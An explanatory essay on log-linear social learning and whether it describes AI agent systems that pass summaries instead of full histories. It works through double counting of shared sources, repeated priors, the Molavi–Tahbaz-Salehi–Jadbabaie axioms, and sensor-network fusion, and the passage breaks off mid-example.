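# Does log-linear social learning describe AI agents that share summaries instead of full histories?

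## Beliefs, summaries and shared sources

Log-linear social learning is a mathematical model of how members of a group form opinions when each can see what the others currently think, but not how they came to think it. Economists apply it to people in social networks, and engineers apply it to networks of sensors. Each member adds its own new evidence to its neighbours' latest beliefs on a logarithmic scale, and ignores where those beliefs came from. Many systems of AI agents look similar, in that an agent reads many documents, writes a page about them, and passes on only the page. Whether the model's results apply to such systems depends on details beyond this surface similarity.

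A bank might ask an AI system whether a firm will default on its loan within the year. A lead agent, which assigns subtasks and writes the final answer, sends out three workers. Their summaries differ in wording and emphasis, but all three predict default. One worker read the firm's audited accounts. The other two read the same credit-rating report, and neither mentioned it by name. The lead agent now has three predictions based on two documents, and nothing in the summaries shows this.

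Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses a similar example with human analysts. Three analysts predict that a firm will default, one after examining its accounts, another after examining payment data from its banks, and the third after interviewing its major suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with detailed and different arguments, all based on one credit-rating report. A show of hands gives the same result in both groups, although the evidence is much thinner in the second. Bara returns to this old problem because agent systems can create the second situation by themselves. They send one document to several workers, give them overlapping search results, or feed one agent's output into another, and then treat the agreement as confirmation.

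### What the three predictions are worth

A *belief* here is a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as 20% that the firm defaults and 80% that it does not. An agent's *prior* is its belief before it sees a given piece of evidence. Suppose the lead's prior probability of default is 20%, because one in five firms of this kind defaults.

Odds are easier to update than probabilities. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a 20% chance of default is odds of 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5, which has a 7/12 chance of winning. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Any base works, but base 2 keeps the arithmetic short. Odds of 1 to 4 become −2, even odds become 0, and odds of 4 to 1 become +2.

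The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one answer divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a worker predicts default for 80% of the firms that later default and for 20% of the firms that do not. The likelihood ratio of a default prediction is 80/20, or 4. (Doctors compute the same number for a diagnostic test by dividing its true positive rate by its false positive rate.) By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If the lead starts with odds of default of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), one default prediction moves it to even odds (50%).

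What a second prediction does depends on how it relates to the one before. Two reports are *conditionally independent* if, for a firm whose fate is already known, one report is no help in guessing the other. Among firms that default, two such workers will both predict default in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. Among firms that do not, they will both do so in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The likelihood ratio of the pair is 64/4 = 16, which is 4 × 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the general form for any number of independent observations. For two reports $E_1$ and $E_2$ and an answer $H$ it is

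$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H)}.$$

Likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Each prediction of default is worth +2 on the log-odds scale, wherever the agent starts:

| Independent predictions of default | Odds of default | Log-odds (base 2) | Probability |
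|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 1 to 4 | −2 | 20% |
| One | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Two | 4 to 1 | +2 | 80% |
| Three | 16 to 1 | +4 | 94% |

Suppose two workers read the same credit-rating report and always draw the same conclusion from it. Both then predict default for 80% of the firms that default, not 64%, and for 20% of the firms that don't. The likelihood ratio of the pair is 4, the same as for one worker alone, so the second summary adds nothing. The three predictions in the bank's case therefore justify an 80% probability of default, but a lead that multiplies three ratios of 4 arrives at 94%.

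That mistake is *double counting*, which means treating reports with a common source as separate evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) write in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that combining reports that share a source of error as if they were independent overstates the evidence. Real workers are seldom perfect copies of each other, though. Two readers of one long report can pick out different facts, or one can misread a table that the other reads correctly. The second summary then adds some evidence, though less than a summary of a new document would. In the bank example, the right answer would then lie between 80% and 94%. Bara points out that agents built on the same language model can also make correlated errors when they extract information, so even three workers with three different documents may not be fully independent.

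*Overconfidence* is stated certainty higher than the evidence supports, or higher than the rate of correct answers justifies. If the lead faces a hundred firms in this position and states a 94% chance of default each time, about eighty of them will default. Its best guess is "default" at either 80% or 94%, so a test that scores only right and wrong answers would not detect the overconfidence. But a bank that calls in loans above 90% would call in these loans at 94% and not at 80%.

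When the answer is a quantity, such as next year's revenue, an agent can state an interval instead of a single probability. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the stated interval, so 95% intervals should have 95% coverage. Double counting lowers coverage because it narrows the interval. If errors are normally distributed, four independent measurements justify an interval half as wide as one measurement does. If an agent halves the interval after receiving four copies of one measurement, which add no information, its 95% intervals will cover the truth only about 67% of the time.

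### Agents, contexts and handoffs

A language model takes in text and produces text. The AI company Anthropic defines an *agent* as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model chooses an action, such as running a search or opening a file, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the *context* as the set of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) available to the model when it produces its next output. Instructions, earlier messages and search results all take up room in the context. To get information from outside its context, an agent has to fetch it with a tool, and it needs some sign that the information exists.

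An agent's *history* is the full record of what it read, did and was told. A *summary* is the shorter text or conclusion it passes on instead, and a *handoff* is the step at which one agent passes its work to another. In the bank's case, each worker's history includes the name of the document it opened. The summary omits that name, so after the handoff the lead can't tell that two workers opened the same document.

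Designers have reasons to accept this loss. The context has a maximum size, and models get worse at using it long before it is full. According to Anthropic, all models recall a given item less accurately as the number of tokens grows, though the decline is milder in some than in others. A worker with its own context keeps its search results out of the lead agent's context. It might go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

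A long history also adds to the cost each time an agent acts, because the model has to process its context at every step. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on coding agents in which hiding old tool results halved the cost compared with leaving the history unchanged. Separate workers can also save time by running in parallel. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a set of independent subtasks then takes as long as the slowest one rather than the sum of them all.

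A single agent can end up in the same position as the lead, working from a summary of its own past. When its conversation nears the context limit, many systems have the model summarise it and start again from the summary, a step engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. A source's name could easily be such a detail, since it seems unimportant until a second report from the same source arrives.

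Some systems pass on the full history. In OpenAI's agent software, the agent that takes over after a handoff sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter. Anthropic's software offers a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the lead's conversation. The worker learns what the lead knew, but its searches and their results stay with the worker, and according to Anthropic's documentation, only its final message returns to the lead. Double counting can therefore still arise when workers report back.

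Practitioners disagree about how much agents should pass on to each other. Zhang and colleagues contrast Anthropic's advice to return condensed summaries with the advice of a practitioner who recommends giving agents each other's full traces. The practitioner blames conflicting results on context that the workers did not share.

### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison between the model and such systems bundles together three claims:

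1. The agents lack the history behind the reports they receive.
2. They combine those reports in log-linear form, so that the log-odds of the new belief are a weighted sum of the log-odds in the reports, plus the agent's own new evidence.
3. Summaries with a common source lead them to double count, and so to state more certainty than the evidence supports.

The claim about history comes from the model's central assumption. In *Learning without Recall* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2015), an agent treats each neighbour as if it had started from some prior and reached its reported belief after one private observation. The agent ignores any earlier history. For an AI system, one can check much of this by reading the text the agent receives. The check is not quite complete, because the assumption concerns what an agent *uses*. A lead agent may ignore all the source names in its context, or it may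 receive only a summary and then reopen the original document.

Log-linear combination is harder to establish. Testing for it requires a probability from each report and one from the agent that combines them, then a check of whether a given report shifts the combined log-odds by the same amount whatever the other reports contain. Most summaries that agents exchange are prose without probabilities. A lead agent that reads three summaries and writes a fourth may behave roughly as if it were adding log-odds, but the system's layout doesn't establish that it does.

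The natural way to test for overconfidence is to hold the evidence fixed and increase the number of reports. Bara did this with a language model that wrote up to 32 reports from a single source, and the coverage of 95% intervals fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. But Bara combined the reports with a formula that assumed they were independent, so the result is strong evidence about how such a formula handles reports written by a language model, and much weaker evidence about how a language model would combine them.

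Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. An analyst who has the complete file and adds up log-odds from independent evidence is applying Bayes' theorem, with no history missing and no excess confidence. If the bank's three workers had read three unrelated documents, the lead could have added everything up without knowing their histories and been right to say 94%. The result also depends on the weights. Suppose each worker started from 20%, moved to 50% after reading, and reported 50%. A lead that averages the three probabilities gets 50%, as does one that gives each worker's log-odds a weight of one third. Both leads have lost the history, and the second follows the log-linear form, but both are less confident than the 80% that the evidence supports.

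Missing history can also hide conflicts between agents' findings. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, workers could summarise their own documents accurately and still omit a figure that contradicted another worker's findings, so the lead missed the conflict. Restoring the history does not guarantee a correct answer. Shao and colleagues told language models which source each report came from and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, which is enough to compute the exact probability. Adding an instruction to count each source only once moved some models closer to that probability and others further from it, depending on how each had weighed the reports before.

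Seven cases test the claims separately. In sensor networks, engineers write the combining rule, so its form is known. The other six involve language models: a lead agent and workers that review business documents for conflicting figures; up to thirty-two reports drawn from one document; models with information about how much their reports depend on each other; copied and reworded reports; models that exchange opinions over many rounds; and summaries written from earlier summaries.

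## The log-linear rule and what is lost without recall

The log-linear model grew out of a simpler one that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. In DeGroot's model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. An agent at 50% that gives equal weight to itself and to a neighbour at 80% moves to 65%. The agents have all their evidence at the start, so averaging can bring them to agree but adds nothing to what the group knows.

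Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, gave the agents new evidence in every round. Each agent sees a *private signal*, a piece of evidence that only it observes, and updates its own belief by Bayes' theorem. It then averages the result with the beliefs its neighbours held a round earlier. Write $\mu_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s belief after round $t$, $\omega_{i,t+1}$ for its next signal, BU for the Bayesian update, and $a_{ij}$ for the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. Then

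$$\mu_{i,t+1} = a_{ii}\,\mathrm{BU}(\mu_{i,t};\,\omega_{i,t+1}) + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\mu_{j,t},$$

where the weights sum to one. Without new signals this is DeGroot's rule. With them, every agent eventually learns the truth, provided that the signals of the whole group can tell the answers apart and that the network is *strongly connected*, meaning that information can travel from any agent to any other. The most influential agents may even have the least informative signals, because the constant flow of new evidence eventually swamps their influence.

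The case for such rules rests on how people behave. A fully Bayesian member of a network would have to remember every belief its neighbours reported, work out where each one came from, and pick out what was new in the latest. Jadbabaie and colleagues call this burden prohibitive even in fairly simple networks. *Bayesian Learning without Recall* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) connects such rules to the psychology of slow and fast thinking. On this account, a person reasons carefully about the first reports from others, then repeats the same step out of habit. The paper cites experiments by Grimm and Mengel and by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri in which simple rules described people's behaviour well. Little of this applies to software, which can easily store every message.

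### From four assumptions to a formula

Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, worked in the other direction. They listed assumptions about how people treat one another's beliefs, and then asked which formulas satisfy them. In their setting an agent first merges the beliefs in its neighbourhood, its own included, by some rule $f$. It then applies Bayes' theorem to its new private signal:

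$$\mu_{i,t+1} = \mathrm{BU}\big(f_{it}(\mu_i^t);\,\omega_{i,t+1}\big).$$

Here $\mu_i^t$ contains everything that agent $i$ and its neighbours have believed up to round $t$. The possible answers are $\theta$, $\hat\theta$ and so on. Four assumptions restrict $f$:

- *Imperfect recall.* An agent treats its neighbours' current beliefs as a complete stand-in for everything they know, and ignores how those beliefs arose. In symbols, $f_{it}(\mu_i^t)$ does not depend on $\mu_{j\tau}$ for any agent $j$ and any round $\tau \le t-1$.
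- *Label neutrality.* The names of the answers make no difference. If $\mathrm{perm}_\sigma$ relabels the answers, then $\mathrm{perm}_\sigma(f_{it}(\mu_i^t)) = f_{it}(\mathrm{perm}_\sigma(\mu_i^t))$.
- *Monotonicity.* If one neighbour becomes more confident in an answer, and in no other answer, then so does the agent. Take two histories $\mu$ and $\nu$ that differ only in $j$'s latest belief. If $\mu_{jt}(\theta) > \nu_{jt}(\theta)$ and $\mu_{jt}(\hat\theta) \le \nu_{jt}(\hat\theta)$ for every other answer, then $f_{it}(\mu_i^t)(\theta) > f_{it}(\nu_i^t)(\theta)$.
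- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* To compare some of the answers, an agent needs only its neighbours' beliefs about those answers relative to one another. If $\mathrm{cond}_{\bar\Theta}$ turns a belief into the belief one would hold after ruling out everything outside the set $\bar\Theta$, then $\mathrm{cond}_{\bar\Theta}(f_{it}(\mu_i^t)) = f_{it}(\mathrm{cond}_{\bar\Theta}(\mu_i^t))$. It makes no difference whether the agent rules out an answer before or after merging.

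With at least three possible answers, only one family of rules satisfies all four. Take any two answers, and write $L_{i,t}$ for the log-odds between them in agent $i$'s belief after round $t$. Molavi and colleagues proved that these log-odds must follow

$$L_{i,t+1} = \Lambda_{i,t+1} + \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ijt}\,L_{j,t}, \qquad a_{ijt} > 0.$$

This equation is the log-linear rule, where $\Lambda_{i,t+1}$ is the logarithm of the new signal's likelihood ratio and the sum runs over $N_i$, the agent and its neighbours. The theorem requires the weights to be positive but does not otherwise restrict them.

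The proof starts from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the merged log-odds between two answers depend only on the neighbours' log-odds between the same two answers. By label neutrality, this dependence is the same function $g$ for every pair. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A against C equal those of A against B plus those of B against C, so $g(x+y) = g(x) + g(y)$. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, and monotonicity makes the weights positive.

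DeGroot's rule satisfies imperfect recall, label neutrality and monotonicity, but not independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that a firm may default, restructure its debt or repay. One analyst gives these outcomes 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. DeGroot's rule with equal weights averages these to 35%, 15% and 50%. If news then rules out repayment, the chance of default becomes 35/50, or 70%. But if the analysts hear the news before they report, they put default at 75% and 50%, and the average is 62.5%. Averaging before the news gives less weight to the second analyst's view of whether default or restructuring is more likely, because that analyst gave the two outcomes only 20% between them. The log-linear rule with weights of one half gives 63% in either order.

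What DeGroot's rule has instead is *separability*: the merged probability of an answer depends only on the neighbours' probabilities for that answer. Molavi and colleagues showed that this assumption, together with the three that DeGroot's rule satisfies, forces the linear form

$$f_{it}(\mu_i^t)(\theta) = c_{it} + \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ijt}\,\mu_{jt}(\theta).$$

The usual DeGroot rule sets $c_{it}$ to zero and makes the weights sum to one. The log-linear rule lacks separability, so the combined probability of one outcome can depend on how agents divide the remaining probability among the others. If two analysts with weights of one half both put default at 50% and split the rest evenly between restructuring and repayment, default stays at 50%. If one of them instead gives restructuring 40% and repayment 10%, and the other does the reverse, default rises to 56%, because the analysts disagree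 about each alternative and agree about default.

With only two answers, neither of these independence assumptions rules anything out, because there is no smaller set of answers to compare and the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other. So on a yes-or-no question, the axioms don't show that an agent must combine beliefs log-linearly, and one has to measure how it combines them. Moderate beliefs make poor tests because the log-linear rule and DeGroot's rule give similar results. Given reports of 50% and 80% with equal weights, DeGroot's rule gives 65% and the log-linear rule gives 67%. Given 50% and 99%, they give 75% and 91%.

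### Three reports from two documents

The bank's three summaries show how much depends on the weights. Suppose default starts at even odds instead of 20%, to match the theorem's assumption that every answer is equally likely at the start. Each worker reads a document with a likelihood ratio of 4 and reports odds of 4:1, or 80%. Two of the workers read the same credit-rating report.

A lead that uses *unit weights* counts each report in full, as if all were independent. It multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 and gets 64:1, or 98.5%. The two documents justify only 4 × 4, which is 16:1, or 94.1%. A lead that gives each report a weight of one third gets 4:1, or 80%, which is the evidence of only one document. Weights of 1 for the worker with the accounts and ½ for each of the others would give the correct 16:1, but the lead would have to know which two workers had the same document to choose them.

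| Documents behind the three reports | Correct odds | Unit weights | Weights of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4:1 (80%) | 64:1 (98.5%) | 4:1 (80%) |
| Two | 16:1 (94.1%) | 64:1 (98.5%) | 4:1 (80%) |
| Three | 64:1 (98.5%) | 64:1 (98.5%) | 4:1 (80%) |

The lead receives the same three reported beliefs in every row, so any rule that uses only those beliefs must give the same answer in every row. That answer can be right in at most one of them.

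*Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic* (Levy and Razin, 2018) studies agents that behave as in the unit-weight column. The heuristic agrees with Bayes' theorem whenever the pieces of information are conditionally independent. When they are not, it models *correlation neglect*, which means treating correlated reports as independent. The paper shows that repeated communication can then shift a consensus over time or drive beliefs to opposite extremes, in contrast to papers that use DeGroot's averaging.

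The column for weights of one third illustrates *unanimity*, which means that an agent whose neighbours all agree adopts their belief unchanged, so that $f_{it}(\mu, \ldots, \mu) = \mu$. A log-linear rule is unanimous exactly when its weights sum to one. Adopting the shared belief unchanged is right if all the agreement comes from one source, and too cautious otherwise. Engineers accept that caution when they use covariance intersection to merge sensor estimates whose correlation is unknown.

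### Two agents that exchange beliefs twice

Agents can double count even if no two of them read the same document. Suppose two agents start at even odds, and each finds independent evidence worth 4:1. They tell each other their beliefs and update, then repeat this once, with no new evidence in either round.

| How the agents combine beliefs | Before talking | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
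|---|---|---|---|
| Unit weights | 4:1 (80%) | 16:1 (94.1%) | 256:1 (99.6%) |
| With recall of earlier beliefs | 4:1 (80%) | 16:1 (94.1%) | 16:1 (94.1%) |
| Averaged log-odds | 4:1 (80%) | 4:1 (80%) | 4:1 (80%) |

Unit weights give exactly the right odds after one exchange, because each agent has combined two independent pieces of evidence. In the next exchange, each agent hears "16:1" from the other and multiplies it by its own 16:1 to get 256:1, although both numbers describe the same two pieces. A third exchange would bring them to 65,536:1. Agents that average log-odds avoid this double counting, but their odds never reflect the added strength of having two pieces of evidence instead of one.

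An agent with recall compares the new report with the old ones. It knows that the other agent used to say 4:1 and that it has itself told that agent 4:1, and together these account for the whole of the 16:1. Molavi and colleagues give the general form of this reasoning. For a Bayesian agent in a suitable network,

$$\log\frac{f_{it}(\mu_i^t)(\theta)}{f_{it}(\mu_i^t)(\hat\theta)} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{j \in N_i} a_{i,t+1;\,j\tau}\,\log\frac{\mu_{j\tau}(\theta)}{\mu_{j\tau}(\hat\theta)}.$$

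This is still log-linear, except that the sum now includes beliefs from every earlier round. The most recent beliefs all have a weight of exactly 1. Older ones can have negative weights, which remove whatever the agent has already counted. For the pair above, the formula gives weights of +1 to the latest beliefs and −1 to those one round older. In the second exchange, the agent therefore multiplies the latest odds, 16 × 16, to get 256, divides by the older odds, 4 × 4, and stays at 16:1. A neighbour's high confidence two rounds ago can lower a Bayesian agent's belief today because the neighbour's new report already includes that confidence.

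This works only in networks that meet a condition on how information travels. If evidence from one agent can reach another by two separate routes, the receiver must also be able to see the first agent's beliefs directly. Otherwise it can't tell how much of the agreement between the two routes comes from their common origin. The bank's credit-rating report, treated as a member of the network, breaks this condition because its content reaches the lead through two workers and the lead never sees the report itself. A lead that remembered every belief its workers had ever stated would still not know that two of them had read the same report. A record of past beliefs is enough to prevent double counting in the case of the pair, but the bank's lead also needs to know which source its workers used.

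*Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) describes log-linear learning as departing from Bayesian rationality "only through imperfect recall". This is true of the rule's form, at least in networks that meet the condition on routes, because a Bayesian agent there also satisfies label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the description leaves out the weights. Deleting the older rounds from the Bayesian formula leaves weights of 1 on the latest beliefs, which gives the unit-weight rule that reached 256:1. Rules whose weights sum to one also change the weights on the latest beliefs, so in this sense they are further from Bayes' theorem, but they do much better in the long run.

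### Priors that count once per agent

Both examples started from even odds, where the prior contributes nothing. Molavi and colleagues assume that all agents start by giving every answer the same probability, so all prior log-odds are zero and counting them repeatedly does no harm. With any other prior, unit weights count the prior once for every agent.

Suppose the default rate is again 20%, or odds of 1:4, but the three workers read three independent documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each worker moves from 1:4 to even odds and reports 50%. The lead, still at 1:4, multiplies its own odds by the odds in the three reports and stays at 20%. The correct answer is 16:1, or 94%. The lead has counted all the evidence but has also counted the prior four times, once in its own belief and once in each report.

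When the prior is above 50%, the same error raises the lead's confidence without any new evidence. Suppose that 80% of a certain kind of firm default, and that three workers search, find nothing relevant, and each report the 80% they began with. A lead that also starts at 80% and uses unit weights arrives at 256:1, or 99.6%. Agents that run on the same language model seem especially prone to this error, since their starting assumptions come from the same training.

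Agents can avoid the error by dividing out the priors, and Rahimian and Jadbabaie build their version of the log-linear rule, in *Learning without Recall*, on this step. They begin with an agent $i$ that has seen one private signal $s_i$, whose probability is $\ell_i(s_i \mid \theta)$ if $\theta$ is true, and then hears its neighbours' first beliefs. Bayes' theorem is easy to apply at this point, because each neighbour's belief $\mu_{j,0}$ came from a prior $\nu_j$ and one signal. Dividing the belief by the prior leaves the signal's contribution, and the agent multiplies these contributions together:

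$$\mu_{i,1}(\theta) \;\propto\; \nu_i(\theta)\,\ell_i(s_i \mid \theta)\prod_{j}\frac{\mu_{j,0}(\theta)}{\nu_j(\theta)}.$$

In the bank's case, dividing each report of even odds by the prior of 1:4 recovers the likelihood ratio of 4. The lead then multiplies 1:4 by 4 × 4 × 4 and reaches the correct 16:1. To do this, it has to know its workers' priors, which summaries seldom include.

The agent departs from Bayes' theorem in the next round, when it repeats the same step although its neighbours' beliefs now rest on more than one signal. It no longer knows what prior would make sense, so it has to assume one, and the results depend heavily on the choice. If it keeps using the original prior, the group is sure to learn the truth only when the agents form a directed circle, in which each listens to exactly one other agent and builds on that agent's belief instead of its own previous one. In such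 a circle, evidence never reaches an agent by two routes. In any other strongly connected network, the influence of the earliest signals multiplies from round to round.

Suppose instead that the agent assumes everyone started from the geometric average of the beliefs it has just heard. Most of the product then cancels, leaving a log-linear rule that gives each of $d$ neighbours a weight of $1/d$. With this rule, the group learns the truth in any strongly connected network that is *aperiodic*, meaning that its loop lengths have no common factor greater than 1. Another remedy is for the agent to pick one neighbour at random in each round and ignore the rest. This also leads to the truth in any strongly connected network.

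Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016) show in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* that repeating a first Bayesian step in the same way produces DeGroot's averaging when the agents estimate a quantity and start without informative priors. But the weights sum to one only if the precision of the observations is suitably balanced among neighbours. The paper treats this as a sign of how fragile DeGroot's rule is.

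Its results on discrete answers are closer to the situation of agents with a fixed set of documents. Each agent gets one signal at the start, and the agents then multiply their beliefs in round after round and reach a consensus. In a balanced network, where each agent listens to as many others as listen to it, they settle on the answer (or answers) that best fits the initial signals. The group also becomes certain that all the other answers are false. An observer with all the signals would still give those answers some probability, in proportion to how well they fit. In the example of the pair, this observer would stay at 94.1%, while the agents with unit weights approach 100%. Rahimian and Jadbabaie call this overconfidence, and it arises even though the signals are independent.

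### Learning in the long run

Most of the well-known theorems about log-linear learning are nevertheless positive, because they concern agents that receive new evidence in every round. Molavi and colleagues proved that if the weights stay fixed and sum to one, all agents in a strongly connected network learn the truth with probability one, even if they don't know the shape of the network or correct for redundancy. As new evidence accumulates, any single piece's share of an agent's total evidence shrinks to zero, so counting a piece twice early on eventually makes little difference.

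When the weights sum to more than one, early evidence gains influence with every round. In another example with two agents, both see misleading signals in the first two rounds, each worth 4:1 against the truth. From the third round on, every signal is worth 4:1 in favour of the truth. The table gives the base-2 log-odds of the true answer, so a negative number means the agent favours the false one.

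| Round | New evidence for each agent | Unit weights | Weights of one half | One observer with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | +2 | −10 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | +2 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | −34 | +2 | +4 |

By the fifth round, the agents with unit weights hold odds of about 17 billion to 1 against the truth, although the evidence has favoured it for three rounds in a row. By then, the agents with weights of one half already favour the truth.

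The general theorem covers rules in which the merged odds between two answers take the form $\psi_i(\mu(\theta))/\psi_i(\mu(\hat\theta))$ for some increasing function $\psi_i$. The log-linear rule uses the product $\prod_j x_j^{a_{ij}}$, and DeGroot's rule uses the sum $\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$. The *degree of homogeneity* of $\psi_i$ is the number $\rho$ for which $\psi_i(\lambda x) = \lambda^{\rho}\psi_i(x)$. For the log-linear rule, $\rho$ is the sum of the weights. Molavi and colleagues showed that if $\rho$ exceeds one, there is a positive probability that all agents become certain of a false answer. Two agents that each give a weight of 1 to themselves and to the other have $\rho = 2$. A lead that gives a weight of 1 to itself and to each of three workers would have $\rho = 4$.

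If $\rho$ is below one, the agents never become certain, because they discount old evidence every round. For example, if the weights sum to one half and each round brings fresh evidence of 4:1, the base-2 log-odds rise from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and level off at 4, which is odds of 16:1.

Weights that sum to one avoid both failures, but the table shows that they also keep the pair's log-odds at half those of the observer with all the evidence. More generally, Molavi and colleagues showed that the speed of learning depends on a weighted average of how informative the agents' signals are, with more weight on agents whose beliefs reach more of the network. For an observer who collected every signal, the speed would depend on the sum instead of the average. In a network of ten equally placed agents, log-odds therefore grow about a tenth as fast as the evidence would justify. The agents eventually learn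 the truth, but until then they are very underconfident.

The weight that agents place on their neighbours can shrink over time, provided it shrinks more slowly than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. If it shrinks much faster than that, agents that depend on others for part of the answer may stop listening before they have heard enough to work it out.

Even unanimous rules can fail if they respond too strongly to disagreement. Molavi and colleagues measure this response by the *logarithmic curvature*,

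$$\kappa_i^{(jl)} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 \log\psi_i}{\partial\log x_j\,\partial\log x_l}\bigg/\left(\frac{\partial\log\psi_i}{\partial\log x_j}\,\frac{\partial\log\psi_i}{\partial\log x_l}\right),$$

for each pair of neighbours $j$ and $l$. It is 0 for the log-linear rule, 1 for DeGroot's rule and −1 for a rule based on the harmonic mean. Positive curvature tilts the merged belief towards the neighbours most confident in an answer, and negative curvature tilts it towards those who doubt the answer most. As long as the curvature stays between −1 and 1, agents with unanimous rules learn the truth with probability one.

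*Supplement to “A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning”* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives counterexamples outside that range. In them, everyone sees everyone's beliefs, but only one agent has any evidence, and that evidence is barely better than a coin toss. If the curvature is 2 and the informed agent's weight is below one half, new evidence pushes the group away from the truth, on average, once the group is nearly sure of it, so the group never settles there. If the curvature is below −1 and the weight is small enough, an early run of misleading signals can carry the group into a region where the average push is towards the false answer, and the group may end up certain of that answer.

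These results apply to groups in which everyone uses a fixed rule. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) extends them to groups whose members combine beliefs differently and change their methods over time, on a schedule fixed in advance. For example, one agent might average probabilities while another averages log-odds, and both might switch later. All of them still learn the truth if every rule is unanimous and has a curvature between −1 and 1, and if nobody stops listening too soon. Their priors may also differ, as long as none of them rules out any possibility.

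Oukaci and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated committee of two engineers, two economists and two managers. The engineers see evidence about a project's technical prospects, the economists see evidence about its costs, and the managers see weak evidence about both. In some runs, everyone switches to the harmonic rule in round 10. Doubt then disappears faster than in runs without the switch, although the committee receives no extra evidence. A harmonic mean lies close to the smallest of its inputs, so an expert who has nearly ruled out an answer leads the others to do the same. An expert who has ruled out the true answer would have the same effect, and Oukaci and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of deference could amplify the errors of a misinformed or manipulative member.

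Their paper also shows that any smooth rule that meets their conditions, including DeGroot's, is equivalent to a log-linear rule whose weights sum to one but change with the beliefs. So if a researcher fits a log-linear formula to a language model's answers and lets the weights vary from case to case, a good fit is very weak evidence for the log-linear claim.

### Conditions that agent systems may not meet

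The positive theorems require a steady flow of new signals and many rounds. A lead agent that sends out three workers, reads their summaries and writes an answer has one round and a fixed set of documents, so it has no later rounds in which to correct early errors. The theorems also cover only the beliefs agents eventually reach. They don't establish whether claims stated with 90% confidence before then are right nine times out of ten. For a system that stops after one round, the three-report example is a better guide than any result about the limit. For agents that debate the same documents over many rounds, the closest results are Rahimian and Jadbabaie's on groups that receive evidence only at the start, where unit weights lead to unjustified certainty.

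The network may also not be strongly connected. In many layouts the workers report to the lead and never hear back, so the lead can't mislead them by repeating their own information as if it were new. This prevents the kind of double counting in the two-agent example, but not the kind in the three-report example.

Molavi and colleagues also assume that, given the true answer, signals are independent across agents. Oukaci and colleagues keep this assumption for their main theorem but call it "very unrealistic", because signals often have a single cause. They believe the theorem would hold without it but have not proved this. The older model of Jadbabaie and colleagues gives their view some support, since it allows signals to be correlated across agents within a round if they are independent between rounds. Evidence from later rounds can then correct a mistake that many agents make in the same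 round.

Agents that run on the same language model could easily violate this weaker condition too, because a model that misreads a certain kind of table in one round will tend to misread it in the next. The theorems also require each agent to have the correct probabilities of its signals under each answer, and an agent that does not account for its own misreading does not have them. More rounds would then add more copies of the error, and choosing weights that sum to one would not remove it.

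## Sensor networks that exchange estimates

Engineers had to deal with shared evidence long before language models existed, in networks of radars, vehicles and robots that each process their own measurements. Suppose a truck and a car both track a van as it approaches a junction. Each runs a *Kalman filter*, a program that predicts where the van will be a moment later and corrects the prediction with every new measurement. The filter outputs an estimated position and a variance, the expected squared error of the estimate. The truck sends these two outputs to the car, but not its measurements.

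Sensor networks that exchange estimates have imperfect recall by design. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes a road network in which vehicles, pedestrians, ground stations and cloud services exchange information. In such a network it quickly becomes impossible to trace which sensor contributed what.

The standard way to combine two estimates is to average them, weighting each by its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the two precisions, and this method gives the same result as Bayes' theorem and the log-linear rule with unit weights.

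### How an estimate comes back as new evidence

Suppose the truck measures the van at 10 metres along the road and the car measures it at 12. The errors are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

1. The truck sends its estimate of 10 to the car.
2. The car adds the precisions, 1 + 1 = 2, and gets 11 metres with a variance of 0.5. This is correct.
3. The car sends this result back to the truck.
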